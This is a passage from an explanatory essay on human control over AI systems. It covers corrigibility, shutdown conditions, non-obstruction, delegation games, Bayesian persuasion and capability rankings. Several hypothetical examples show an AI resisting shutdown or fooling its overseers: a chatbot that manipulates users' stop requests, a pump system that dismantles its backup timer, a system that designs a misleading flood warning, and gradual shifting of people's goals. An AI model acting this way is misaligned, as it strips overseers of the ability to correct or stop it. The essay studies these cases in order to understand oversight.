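Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. People in control may give contradictory or malevolent orders, and putting the AI in control means people lose it. But a car that chooses its own route and stops on request splits control between the car and its passenger. This isn't perfectly safe, because the passenger could order a stop in a dangerous place, but a foolish passenger has fewer ways to cause harm than in a car that obeys every command.

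### Obedience, vigilance and caution

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote the 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under that definition, a corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets most of this aside and concentrates on shutdown requests. It requires that, in specified circumstances, an agent not try to prevent these requests. The agent may still encourage them, since that could be desirable if its own actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

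A corrigible agent keeps a person able to correct it, but it doesn't have to share that person's other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent whose only goal is to remain correctable. When the person orders pictures of cats, the agent draws them despite having no interest in cats, because ignoring even one order would reduce the person's power over it.

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility precise enough to prove results about. In their *shutdown problem*, the agent acts, the overseer may request shutdown, the agent responds, the system either shuts down or keeps running, and the overseer gets some utility $U$. They separate the agent's response from the shutdown itself because an agent that tries to comply may already have created other agents that keep running. Their example is a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend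 talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or ignore the request and open a new chat window.

Let $R = 0$ stand for a request to shut down, $i$ for what the overseer knows when deciding, and $U_{\text{off}}$ for the utility if the system shuts down. A utility of zero counts as acceptable. Carey and Everitt state three conditions.

*Obedience* means that the system certainly shuts down if someone requests it:

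$$P(\text{off} \mid \text{do}(R=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means that the condition covers requests made for any reason, including in situations where this overseer would not normally make one.

*Vigilance* means that the overseer requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse in expectation:

$$E[U \mid i] < E[U_{\text{off}} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; R = 0.$$

*Caution* means that shutting the system down is acceptable on average:

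$$E[U_{\text{off}}] \ge 0.$$

On the earlier figures for the town council with the AI-run pumps, leaving the system on is better than using the timer if it causes a flood one winter in ten, but worse if it does so one winter in five. A council that never touches the switch is therefore vigilant at the lower rate but not at the higher one, even if it believes the rate is one in ten. It could become vigilant by switching to the timer every year, but then it would get nothing from the AI. With a reliable flood warning, it could switch only when necessary and, at the higher rate, expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, since a dry winter is worth 10 and a winter on the timer 0. Vigilance is possible with any amount of information, but better information lets the council keep more of the AI's benefit.

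Together the three conditions guarantee that the agent does the overseer no harm on average. Take any situation the overseer might be in. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant overseer requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the result is the same as shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over all the situations gives

$$E[U] \ge E[U_{\text{off}}] \ge 0.$$

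The proof places no limit on how capable the agent is. But the agent's behaviour has to ensure vigilance with certainty, and a more capable agent may have more ways to undermine that vigilance.

Without caution, the agent could protect itself from shutdown by becoming indispensable. Suppose the pump system dismantles the old timer, so that switching the system off guarantees a flood, worth −50. If leaving it on is worth −20, a vigilant council leaves it on. The system would obey a shutdown request, and the council is right not to make one, but the result for the town is still far below acceptable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can respond to every correction and still do harm, or ignore correction and do good. This is compatible with Carey and Everitt's guarantee, which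 requires vigilance and caution as well as a responsive agent.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to verify, because both definitions contain the overseer's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools that detect lying by inspecting a model's internals, and training that favours small or reversible effects.

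### Changing one's mind

Carey and Everitt propose testing whether people are really in control by asking whether the agent would still obey them if they changed their minds. They make this precise with an earlier idea called *non-obstruction*. An agent is non-obstructive over a range of possible changes if, after each one, the overseer would still do at least as well on average as if the agent were shut down. Each change gives the overseer new wishes and the new behaviour that goes with them.

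An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. Obedience doesn't depend on why someone requests shutdown, so the agent remains obedient after the change, and vigilance is preserved by assumption. The overseer therefore still does at least as well as under shutdown. For the other direction, suppose an agent ignores requests in one rare situation, and an overseer makes a request in exactly that situation and finds being ignored disastrous. If the disaster is bad enough, the overseer does worse on average than under shutdown, so the agent is obstructive. A similar construction works for a lapse in vigilance.

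The theorem covers only changes of mind that preserve vigilance, so it gives no guarantee if people also stop paying attention. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution either. The pump system that dismantled the timer could pass the test because people would be free to switch it off, even though doing so would have terrible consequences.

Alignment alone does not give humans control. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, whether or not anyone asks it to. If it is also cautious, it does no harm on average. But a shutdown-aligned agent can still manipulate and disobey its users. Suppose a chatbot manipulates the users who benefit from the conversation into asking it to stop, and the others into asking it to continue. If it then does the opposite of what each user asks, it shuts down exactly when it should.

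Say that half the users gain 1 from further conversation, half lose 1, and shutdown is worth 0. Both chatbots then produce an average of 1/2. But suppose the users come to care only about being obeyed, which is worth 1, while being disobeyed is worth −1:

| What users want | Obedient chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only if it benefits them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
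| To have their request followed | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Always shutting down scores 0 in the second row because it follows half the requests and goes against the other half. The manipulative chatbot behaves as it did before but is now worse than no chatbot, because it gave users what they wanted only when that matched what it had worked out they wanted.

### Control as alignment plus capability

Other researchers define control so that it includes alignment. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people (principals) who leave all decisions to machines (agents). It defines a principal's control over an agent as the degree to which the agent acts in line with the principal's preferences. This depends on how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's and how good the agent is at pursuing its own, so the paper measures these two factors separately,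 each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Utility has no natural zero or unit, so Sourbut and colleagues first put both utility functions on a common scale. One way is to subtract the average from each and divide by its overall size. If $\hat{u}$ and $u$ are the rescaled functions of the principal and the agent, their *individual alignment* is

$$IA = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert,$$

where the bars measure the size of the difference. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. *Individual capability* is the share of the available utility that the agent obtains for itself, given what the other agents do:

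$$IC = \frac{u_{\text{achieved}} - u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}.$$

For example, suppose a car assigns a value of 2 to the beach road, 1 to the motorway and 0 to the town centre. Its passenger assigns 2 to the beach road, 1 to the town centre and 0 to the motorway. Their alignment is 1/2. With a capability of 1, the car takes the beach road, which the passenger likes most, but with a capability of 1/2 it takes the motorway, which the passenger likes least. If roadworks close the beach road, even the fully capable car takes the motorway. The alignment score reflects this disagreement about the other two routes even when the beach road is open and the car takes it. If alignment were 0, any increase in the car's capability would make the passenger worse off.

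In these games only the agents can act, so the people they act for can't intervene. An agent with a perfect score on both measures counts as perfectly controlled even though nobody can overrule it. If people's preferences changed, the alignment score would fall, but they couldn't do anything about it. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure how well delegation serves people's present wishes, which is useful to know, but they don't measure whether people could enforce new ones.

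Sourbut and colleagues also show that even if each person controls their own AI system, humanity may not control the overall outcome. In their main example, each of two cars gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The best average they can achieve is 4, with one car on each road. But each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two capable cars that pursue their own preferences both take it and average only 3. If the passengers share their cars' preferences, each passenger has perfect control in this sense, but together they miss the best available result. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation and prove that in some games it can deprive people of nearly everything they could gain.

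### Is alignment enough?

Some researchers think alignment is the only kind of control worth having over a far more capable agent. Yampolskiy quotes Everitt and Hutter as saying that people may find it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but that designers have a key advantage because they choose the system's goals. They argue that greater intelligence is no threat if the system only ever strives to help people achieve their own goals. On this view, people don't need an override if the designers succeed in giving the system such goals, and an override probably wouldn't work if they fail.

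The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to avoid specifying those goals in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the usual approach to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In Russell's assistance approach, as *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) summarises it, the system is uncertain about people's objectives and remains open to correction and shutdown. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction, as researchers first proved in a simple model called the off-switch game.

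Carey and Everitt prove a similar result about a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent that decides whether it shuts down and doesn't always do so. Suppose that whenever someone requests shutdown, or fails to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is the better option. Then it can remain aligned only by keeping the overseer vigilant and obeying the requests it receives. While the agent is uncertain, alignment therefore gives the overseer a good deal of control. But an agent that is very good at working out what people want may no longer be uncertain, and the result then doesn't show that it must obey to remain aligned. The manipulative chatbot is such an agent. The link between alignment and control could therefore weaken as agents become more capable.

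Supporters of alignment can reply that this is desirable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. However, this depends on the agent having a good model of the person. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent manipulates an operator's report and then corrects for the distortion it expects. If its model of the operator is right, the expected utility is more than 2/3. If the operator is immune to manipulation, the "correction" makes every choice wrong and the expected utility is −2/3. An agent that follows the report without manipulating it gets 2/3 with either operator, so it gives up a small gain to avoid a large loss.

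In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) objects to relying on alignment even if the agent's model is perfect. He draws on Philip Pettit's theory that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. People ruled by a benevolent dictator are still not free, because they can't stop the dictator from acting against their interests. Sparrow argues that an AI that asks people what they want and then does it wouldn't solve this problem, because a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. People remain subject to a superintelligence's will if it refrains from harming them only because it doesn't want to.

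Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. That may be true, but it is a claim about the value of control. Someone could accept it and still agree with Sparrow that people under such an AI would have lost control.

Sparrow's test is also harder to pass than Carey and Everitt's. They hold the agent's behaviour fixed and ask what happens if the human changes their mind, while Sparrow asks what happens if the agent does. An agent that would obey every request, but could refuse if it came to want to, is non-obstructive but still dominates people in Sparrow's sense. To pass Sparrow's test, people would need something closer to a forcing strategy, which works against everything the agent could do. Some researchers pursue a version of this called "AI control", which covers safety measures meant to work even if a model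 is uncooperative.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a paradox in which a corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints that it could overcome. It might accept them because it values doing so, but building such an agent is itself an alignment problem. The constraints might instead be impossible for any intelligence to bypass, but nobody has demonstrated such constraints for a superintelligence. Or the agent might be unable to bypass them, but then it isn't the kind of agent that raised the concern. The paper also leaves open the possibility that an agent could come to endorse corrigibility through its own reasoning.

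Researchers have made some progress on building agents that value accepting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that it no longer gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown or changes to the goal. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates, so accepting an update doesn't lower the score. In the paper's tests, on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came. This work makes it more plausible that an AI could accept correction willingly, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants people to be safe even if the AI stops being willing.

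The philosopher Carlsmith defines the alignment problem in terms of results, which avoids a choice between alignment and control. People solve it if they build superintelligent agents, can safely use those agents' main beneficial abilities, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid a "loss of control". He uses that phrase only for scenarios in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. This standard is much weaker than Yampolskiy's permanent safety and control, because the agents don't need to share human values completely and the solution doesn't need to last forever.

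Carlsmith doesn't count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control. If people willingly let AI systems run every company, court and army, they may no longer be in control, but they haven't *lost* control in his sense. It still matters whether they can take the power back. In one of his examples, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army. The general hasn't gone rogue if it invades a neighbour as the dictator intended, but it has if it refuses to hand back the army when the dictator asks.

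### Humans aligned with ants

A change of mind can help people only if they understand enough to have a view. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes, as the ants understand them. He sets aside whether this is feasible and uses seven invented memoirs by ant-aligned humans to explore whether the ants could consider the result a success.

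In several of the memoirs, the humans help only in ways ants can understand, so they achieve little. Humans who only build bridges and kill anteaters never study disease, and can't help when the colonies start dying. In other memoirs, the humans study disease and discover that a fungus is responsible. Some of them still do only their usual tasks. Some are allowed only to give information, and can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Others are allowed to act on what they know, but only in ways ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal.

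Humans with more freedom do things that the ants can't judge. In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they couldn't object to one. In another, the humans must leave the ant hill unchanged, and they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, because ants that could understand the question would no longer be the same creatures.

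A stop signal would still give the ants some control. Suppose they could release a scent that made every human stop work and leave. They could release it whenever too many ants died, without understanding anteater farms. But ants also die from fungal infections, and then only the humans might be able to save them. Even if the humans obeyed every time, the ants might not know when to give the order. They could always send the humans away to be safe, but they would lose the bridges as well as the farms. A large enough gap in understanding could leave the weaker party able to refuse help but unable to direct it.

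Conitzer allows that the gap between a future AI and people could be smaller than the gap between people and ants. An AI might go only a little further than the best human experts, and people could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. He isn't confident of this, because human brains may be unable to learn some important things. He points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He finds it more realistic that an AI could far surpass people in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding remained weaker than theirs in some ways. People might then fail to understand its methods but still be able to judge its results, as the councillors can see whether a street has flooded.

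## How control differs from influence

People may be able to change what an AI system does without being able to guarantee it, while the system also changes what they do. Influence here means changing the probability of an outcome or of someone else's choice. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, started from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. A police officer who diverts drivers has power over them, but someone on a street corner who commands them to keep right doesn't, because they would keep right anyway.

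Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

$$M = p_1 - p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and $p_2$ is the chance if A doesn't. In his example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 percent, the professor has no power over the student's reading. If a threat to fail the student raises it to 99 percent, $M$ is 0.98. The measure can be negative, as when a parent's request to mow the lawn always sends the child off to swim. It also doesn't depend on what A intends, so an AI system could influence people a great deal without aiming to.

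Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but accepted that many purposes require distinguishing them. The distinction matters here because two parties can influence the same outcome in opposite directions at once. Suppose a town votes on a new dam. The chance of a yes is 50 percent if both sides campaign or neither does, 70 percent if only the supporters campaign, and 30 percent if only the opponents do. Each side's campaign then shifts the chance of a yes by 20 points in its own favor, whatever the other side does. But if the supporters could force a yes, the opponents couldn't force a no. "People will influence a superintelligence" and "a superintelligence will influence people" could therefore both be true, and neither would establish who controls anything.

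Someone with the highest possible score on Dahl's measure can still be unable to force an outcome when another person resists. Suppose two people stand at either end of a staircase, each with a switch for the same light. If one does nothing, the other can turn the light on with certainty, so $M$ is 1 for each of them. But neither can keep the light on if the other wants it off. Max Weber's older definition of power, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, covers this case by requiring that people can realise their will "even against the resistance of others". However, it refers to the *chance* of doing so without specifying how large that chance must be.

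### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence people's behaviour: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. An overseer can try to stop an AI system from bribing or threatening anyone, but will usually still need information from it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how far information alone can influence even a listener who reasons perfectly.

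A judge wants only to reach correct verdicts, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. She and the prosecutor both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether the defendants are guilty or not. He chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

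With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30 percent likely to be guilty. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, and she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

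| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 100 |

At exactly 50 percent the judge is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. This assumption hardly matters, since flagging 29 innocent people instead of 30 would make her prefer to convict.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. Evidence can raise or lower the judge's estimate of guilt in a particular case, but across all cases her estimates have to average 30 percent. If she convicts a share $c$ of defendants, each with an estimate of at least 50 percent, then

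$$0.5 \times c \le 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad c \le 0.6.$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would win the prosecutor more convictions. A superhumanly intelligent prosecutor would therefore face the same limit, as long as the judge kept reasoning correctly from the right starting probability of guilt. A stricter standard of proof lowers the limit. If the judge required 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9).

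### What the judge has lost

The judge still decides every case, nobody can overrule her, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. But a boss who knows too little about the alternatives does better to approve it, because the subordinate's favourite project is on average good for her too, and choosing blindly could be disastrous.

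Suppose the boss learns enough to choose for herself 20 percent of the time, and the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time, whether or not the boss is. The boss then chooses in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent, even though the boss has all the formal authority. In the other 8 percent, no project goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, and people overseeing a much faster AI system would probably face both.

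The judge can evaluate the evidence she is given, but she has no say over what evidence exists. She still decides each verdict, but she has lost much of her real authority over how many people go to prison. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor could replace his evidence with a bare recommendation, "convict" or "acquit", based on the same test, and she would follow it every time. An overseer's approval rate is therefore poor evidence of who is really deciding. The prosecutor's real authority is limited, because if he recommended convicting everyone, she would ignore him and acquit them all.

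The judge could recover her authority with a second source of information. Suppose an independent test, correct 60 percent of the time, divides the 60 flagged defendants into 30 who look guilty, of whom 18 are guilty, and 30 who look innocent, of whom 18 are innocent. If she follows the test, she gets 76 verdicts right instead of 70, provided the prosecutor hasn't redesigned his investigation in response.

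She could also commit in advance to acquit unless the evidence leaves no doubt. The prosecutor would then do best to investigate fully, and she would get all 100 verdicts right. The rule would be hard to keep, because she would have to acquit a defendant who was 99 percent likely to be guilty. It also works only if the prosecutor can produce conclusive evidence. Similarly, people could refuse any plan that an AI system hadn't fully justified, but if they couldn't follow a full justification, they would refuse good plans as well as bad ones.

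### Influence without capture

The judge gets 70 verdicts right whether she follows the prosecutor's evidence or ignores it. Evidence can't, on average, leave someone worse off by her own standards if she knows how it was produced and reasons correctly, because she can always disregard it. The prosecutor has influenced the judge's decisions without capturing her, but he has kept the whole benefit of the investigation for himself, since a complete one would have given her 30 more correct verdicts.

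The town council could end up in the same position. Using the earlier figures, a dry winter under the AI system is worth 10, a flood −50 and a winter on the timer 0, so the system stays on if the council thinks the chance of a flood is one in six or less. Suppose the system would let the streets flood in 20 winters out of 100, can tell in advance which ones, and designs its own warning light to stay in charge of the pumps as often as possible.

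Suppose the council is always vigilant and the off switch always works, but the light comes on before only 4 of the 20 floods. The system then runs the pumps in the other 96 winters, and 16 of those flood. That is exactly one in six, so the council leaves the system on. Its average result is (80 × 10 − 16 × 50)/100 = 0, the same as using the timer every year. If the light had come on before every flood, the average would have been 8.

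The judge is protected only if she knows how the prosecutor designed the test. If she wrongly believed that the test never flagged innocent people, he could flag all 100 defendants. She would convict them all and get only 30 verdicts right, far fewer than if she had ignored him. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, they are probably not fully rational. A more capable persuader gains nothing against a perfect reasoner, but it may be better at finding ordinary people's mistakes.

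*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a group can lose even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose three voters decide by majority on a proposal that will make one of them gain 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Each is equally likely to be the winner. With no further information, each expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote no. If they knew who would win, the two losers would still vote it down. But a politician who wants the proposal to pass can commission a truthful study that identifies just one of the losers. The other two then each have an even chance of winning, so they expect to gain 0.05 and outvote the third.

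The proposal therefore always passes, and before the study each voter's expected loss is 0.3. Requiring unanimity would block it in this case, because the voter identified as the loser would vote no. Any body that oversees AI on humanity's behalf will probably be a group, so it can't rely on the guarantee that holds for a single judge.

### How much influence amounts to control

Some researchers define control in terms of influence. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write that system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of states. The EA Forum page *Limits to Control*, which is about research into why people could never control fully autonomous AI, uses this definition.

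If the definition requires only occasional success, the prosecutor and the judge control each other. His choice of test leads her to convict, and she could make him flag about 3 innocent people instead of 30 by raising her standard for conviction to 90 percent. This weak form of control is so easy to have that people would almost certainly have it over a superintelligence too.

If A has to succeed every time, control under this definition is close to forcing. The prosecutor then doesn't control the judge, because an innocent defendant has only a 43 percent chance of conviction. Brcic and Yampolskiy probably intend something like this stronger reading, since they explain that "control" usually means output controllability, an engineering term for the ability to control a system's output. *Limits to Control* also requires safety to last forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. A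 proof that people can't have this kind of control wouldn't show how much influence they could have. If they could raise the chance of a safe outcome from 50 to 95 percent, they would have good reason to do so even without a guarantee.

Between these extremes, someone has to choose a level of reliability. Chin and colleagues rule out only success that is down to chance alone. For a yes-or-no question, a chosen level implies a minimum amount of influence. Say that A wants to get whichever answer it prefers with probability at least $r$. The chance of a yes must then be at least $r$ when A wants a yes and at most $1-r$ when A wants a no, so A has to be able to move it by at least

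$$r - (1 - r) = 2r - 1.$$

For 95 percent reliability, A needs an influence of at least 0.9. Dahl's professor meets this threshold, because the book has a 99 percent chance of being read if he makes the threat and a 99 percent chance of being left unread if he doesn't. In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 40 percent chance of increasing taxes if the president makes a televised appeal and a 10 percent chance if the president stays silent. This president can usually avoid a tax increase by staying silent but can't usually get one, and so influences taxes without controlling them.

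These figures describe control only if they remain accurate when the other party resists. Dahl assumes that nothing else in the student's situation changes, but a student who complained to the dean might get the threat withdrawn. An influence of 0.98 may drop if the agent looks for a way around it, as may the catch rate of the monitor with one unwatched channel.

### When influence reaches the overseer's goals

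The judge's protection also depends on her standards staying fixed. Suppose the prosecutor first convinces her that freeing a guilty person is three times as bad as convicting an innocent one. She should now convict whenever guilt is at least 25 percent likely, so she convicts all 100 defendants without any investigation. This is better than acquitting them all by her new standard, but much worse by her old one, because 30 verdicts are correct instead of 70. A guarantee that she is "no worse off by her own standards" therefore doesn't protect her when the prosecutor has chosen those standards.

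Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, distinguishes influence from control with the example of an autocrat and a persuasive adviser. For Ingham, people control a policy if it would be whatever they wanted it to be. If the adviser can convince the autocrat of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment, the autocrat loses control over unemployment but still controls the policy, because it still depends on what the autocrat wants. But if the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy, the adviser would control policy through the autocrat, even though every official would still obey the autocrat's orders. Similarly, if an AI system had that much power over people's wishes, they would not be in control even if it obeyed them perfectly.

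Teachers, friends and advertisers all influence what people want, but few would say that any of them controls society. The difference again depends on reliability, on whether someone can give people any goals they choose or only nudge them now and then. Ingham argues that political parties can usually only nudge. Supporters follow their party's position because they take it as a sign that a policy fits their values. If a right-wing party suddenly backed a huge expansion of welfare, many supporters would stop trusting its positions instead of changing their own. Rival parties also pull voters in different directions, which makes it hard for any one group to decide what the public as a whole wants.

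These limits are weaker against gradual change. Ingham accepts that a party may not lose its supporters' trust over small or infrequent departures, and an AI adviser that shifted people's aims slightly each year might never provoke the reaction that a sudden change would. Relying on several AI advisers would help only if they were real rivals rather than copies of one system with the same leanings.

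Chin and colleagues count setting and resetting goals as part of control, so on their account an AI could take control from people by influencing their goals, even if it carried out every instruction. The loss could be hard to notice. Dahl describes a company whose top officials comply at once with every new policy the president announces. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had first proposed each policy to the president.

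## Can all agents be ranked by capability?

People can agree on every test result and still disagree about which of two parties is more capable. Suppose an overseer H and an AI system A each attempt to diagnose many faults and plan many repairs. H succeeds at 90 percent of the diagnoses and 30 percent of the plans, while A succeeds at 60 percent of the diagnoses and 80 percent of the plans.

The most cautious way to rank agents is by *dominance*. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Dominance requires no judgement about which tasks matter more, and it never ranks agents in a cycle, but it gives only a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Neither H nor A dominates the other, so by this standard neither is more capable.

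A weighted average ranks any two agents, but someone has to choose the weights:

| Weight on diagnosis | Weight on planning | H's score | A's score | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | H |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | A |

H is ahead whenever diagnosis has more than 62.5 percent of the weight. If A raised its success at diagnosis to 90 percent, no choice of weights could put H ahead. In general, A scores at least as high as H under every choice of weights if and only if A does at least as well on every task. The ranking is therefore independent of the weights only when one agent dominates the other.

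In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proves a similar result about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Whether a system counts as general depends on how often each kind of task comes up, and a tiny change in those frequencies can reverse the answer. For example, a system that only just meets a required success rate of 95 percent will fall below it if a kind of task it always gets wrong becomes slightly more common. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined rather than false if it doesn't specify the tasks.

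### One score for every agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a principled way to choose the weights. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game that pays for each win. The *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ is

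$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Agents score higher under these weights if they look for simple patterns first.

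Because every agent gets a single number, any two agents can be compared, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The ranking fits some common intuitions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that learns which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher. No program can calculate the scores exactly, since $K$ is uncomputable, but Legg and Hutter offer them as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

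Other researchers object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. An AI system could therefore outperform people in nearly every complicated environment and still rank below them.

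A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The language corresponds to what Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. Switching to another machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but in a ranking each bit of change doubles or halves a weight.

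A one-bit difference in complexity is enough to reverse the order of H and A. If diagnosis and planning are two environments that are equally complex on one machine, they have equal weights and A is ahead. If planning takes one more bit than diagnosis on another machine, diagnosis has two-thirds of the weight and H is ahead, by 0.70 to 0.67.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's score. Suppose an environment gives the full reward for doing nothing on the first step, and no reward, ever, for doing anything else on that step. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. On that machine, an agent that never does anything scores at least 0.999, and any agent that acts on the first step scores at most 0.001. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable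 agent comes close to the highest possible score on some machine. They also prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest score on its own machine, comes close to the lowest on others. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a related result from 2009 that, for any single environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment.

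"A is simply smarter than H" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a reference machine or a set of tasks. If "more intelligent" could mean "higher on some reference machine", then an agent that never does anything would count as more intelligent than people on some machine. Even a child could control that agent, so the claim that people can't control an agent more intelligent than themselves would be false.

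Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, sampled programs from a simple machine and found that the test behaved sensibly. It was the first machine they tried, and minor changes to it made little difference, but they acknowledge that this is only one data point. Leike and Hutter note that an attempt to identify a naturally best machine failed. Requiring a short translation into some trusted machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose that machine.

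*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine, so a rule counts as simple if it is short in human terms. The test asks AI systems to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A question's difficulty is the number of bits needed to state the rule, given the terms already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model takes to apply it. Across twelve AI models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

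The examiner starts from the rule and only has to check that it produces the sequence, which is much easier than finding the rule. A fairly small model can therefore set and verify questions that far stronger models can't answer. This is encouraging because overseers will need to measure systems more capable than themselves. But the test gives a total order only for the ability to find patterns in sequences, and a different reference model might order the systems differently.

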